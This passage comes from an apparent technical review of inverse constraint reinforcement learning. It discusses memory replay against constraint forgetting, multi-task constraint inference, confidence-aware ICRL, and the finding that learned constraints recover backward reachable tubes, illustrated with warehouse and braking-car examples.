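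To prevent what Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting, the method stores the states that looked most clearly forbidden in each round and keeps training on them. Once the policy learns to avoid a forbidden area, it stops producing examples there, and later updates may make the network classify the area as safe again. Near the end of training, the policy and the demonstrator visit almost the same states, so the updates conflict and have a nearly random effect on the network.

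Peng and Billard ran each method five times with the same demonstrations and settings, changing only the initial parameters of the policy and constraint networks. This design measures variance between runs more directly than the other constraint experiments here. They recorded how often the policy broke the true constraint and how well the learned forbidden region overlapped with the true one, measured as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

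In the first two tasks, a simulated point robot had to stay between two walls or go around an irregular obstacle. The new method had higher overlap, fewer violations and less variation between runs than MECL. In the third task, a four-legged robot had to stay away from a straight wall. The two methods had similar results, and the new method had no violations.

The comparison with MECL doesn't show which change helped, because the methods also used different thresholds and some different network sizes. Comparing runs with and without the memory is more informative. Without the memory, the overlap in the obstacle task kept fluctuating after two million steps, so the recovered constraint would have depended on when training stopped.

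This is good evidence that replaying old examples can make constraint learning more stable, at least on small tasks with complicated boundaries. However, both measures compare each run only with the truth, and two runs that each overlap the true region by 0.8 could overlap each other by only 0.6. Parts of the obstacle were also still wrong at the end, which Peng and Billard attribute to the demonstrations being few and covering only part of the floor.

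### Demonstrations from several tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations from several tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. For each task, the method trains a policy that obeys the current constraint. It then looks for the constraint that most penalises these policies relative to the demonstrators, averaged over the tasks.

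In the warehouse, observing a second task can help distinguish between P and Q. Suppose one recorded trip along the top row leaves the two squares equally likely to be forbidden. If a worker then delivers a parcel to Q, Q must be allowed, and P is the only single square that can explain the detour. Another trip to the exit along the top row would have been less useful, because it would have led the method to forbid both squares.

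However, the tasks must share the constraint. If workers may enter Q with a parcel but not with a forklift, combining demonstrations of the two tasks will make Q look safe for both.

### Confidence in a constraint

When there are few demonstrations, an analyst may prefer a constraint that is probably too strict to one that may be too loose. Liu and colleagues describe confidence-aware ICRL, a method by Subramanian and colleagues that lets the analyst choose a confidence level. It aims to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

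Like Bayesian IRL, the method works with a distribution instead of a single estimate. For each trajectory, a network produces a beta distribution over the trajectory's feasibility, from 0 to 1. The method then uses a low point of this distribution. At 90% confidence, this is the value that the feasibility has a 90% chance of exceeding.

For example, a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 has a mean of 0.8, but the method would use 0.63. With parameters 80 and 20, the mean is the same, but the method would use 0.75. The network is built to produce larger parameters when it has more demonstrations, which makes the constraint less conservative. An analyst can also use the confidence level to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations.

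The confidence level reflects uncertainty from limited demonstrations, not variation between seeds. The distribution comes from a trained network, so two runs could recover different constraints at the same confidence level.

### States where failure is inevitable

Even perfect constraint learning may recover something other than the rule the demonstrator followed. Suppose a driver's only rule is not to hit a wall. At 10 metres per second, a car that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop. A safe driver will therefore never be 5 metres from the wall at that speed, so the learned constraint may rule out that state, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

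In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *failure set*, which contains the states where the agent has already failed, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also contains the states from which failure is inevitable. They prove that the best policy is the same whether the agent has to avoid the failure set or the whole tube. No number of safe demonstrations can therefore show which of the two the demonstrator was trying to avoid.

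They also prove that an idealised version of ICRL recovers the tube. The proof compares an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a policy that has no constraint. The policy visits every state, while the demonstrator visits every state except those inside the tube. The best classifier gives each state a cost equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's visit frequency to the demonstrator's. This cost is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

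Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state, so a method may also forbid safe states that are missing from the recordings. A penalty on the size of the constraint could instead lead the method to forbid fewer states, since the smaller failure set explains the same behaviour.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version of the car had strong control over its speed and steering, and another had weak control. For each version, they applied the method of Kim, Swamy and colleagues to demonstrations from about 200 tasks and calculated the true tube separately. With three seeds, the learned constraints approximated the tubes, including the larger one for the less agile car. The errors were mostly in areas with few demonstrations.

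The tube depends on how the car moves, so a constraint learned from one car may not suit another. If the car in the wall example could slow down only half as quickly, it would need 20 metres to stop instead of 10. A constraint learned from that slower-braking car's driver would make the original car stay 20 metres from the wall at the same speed, although 10 would be enough. This would happen even if every run recovered the same constraint.

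Transfer in the other direction is safer. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint from a very agile system works well on a less agile one, because the agile system's tube is almost the same as the failure set. They expect the less agile system to be overly cautious if the first is only moderately agile, but this seems too pessimistic. A car with weak brakes already has to stay 20 metres from an obstacle, so a learned rule to stay 10 metres away doesn't restrict it further. The same is true whenever the new system's tube contains the old system's tube.

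To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. They leave testing this to future work. With the two cars, it would give a distance of 10 metres, because the result can get no closer to the wall than the constraint learned from the car with the best brakes.
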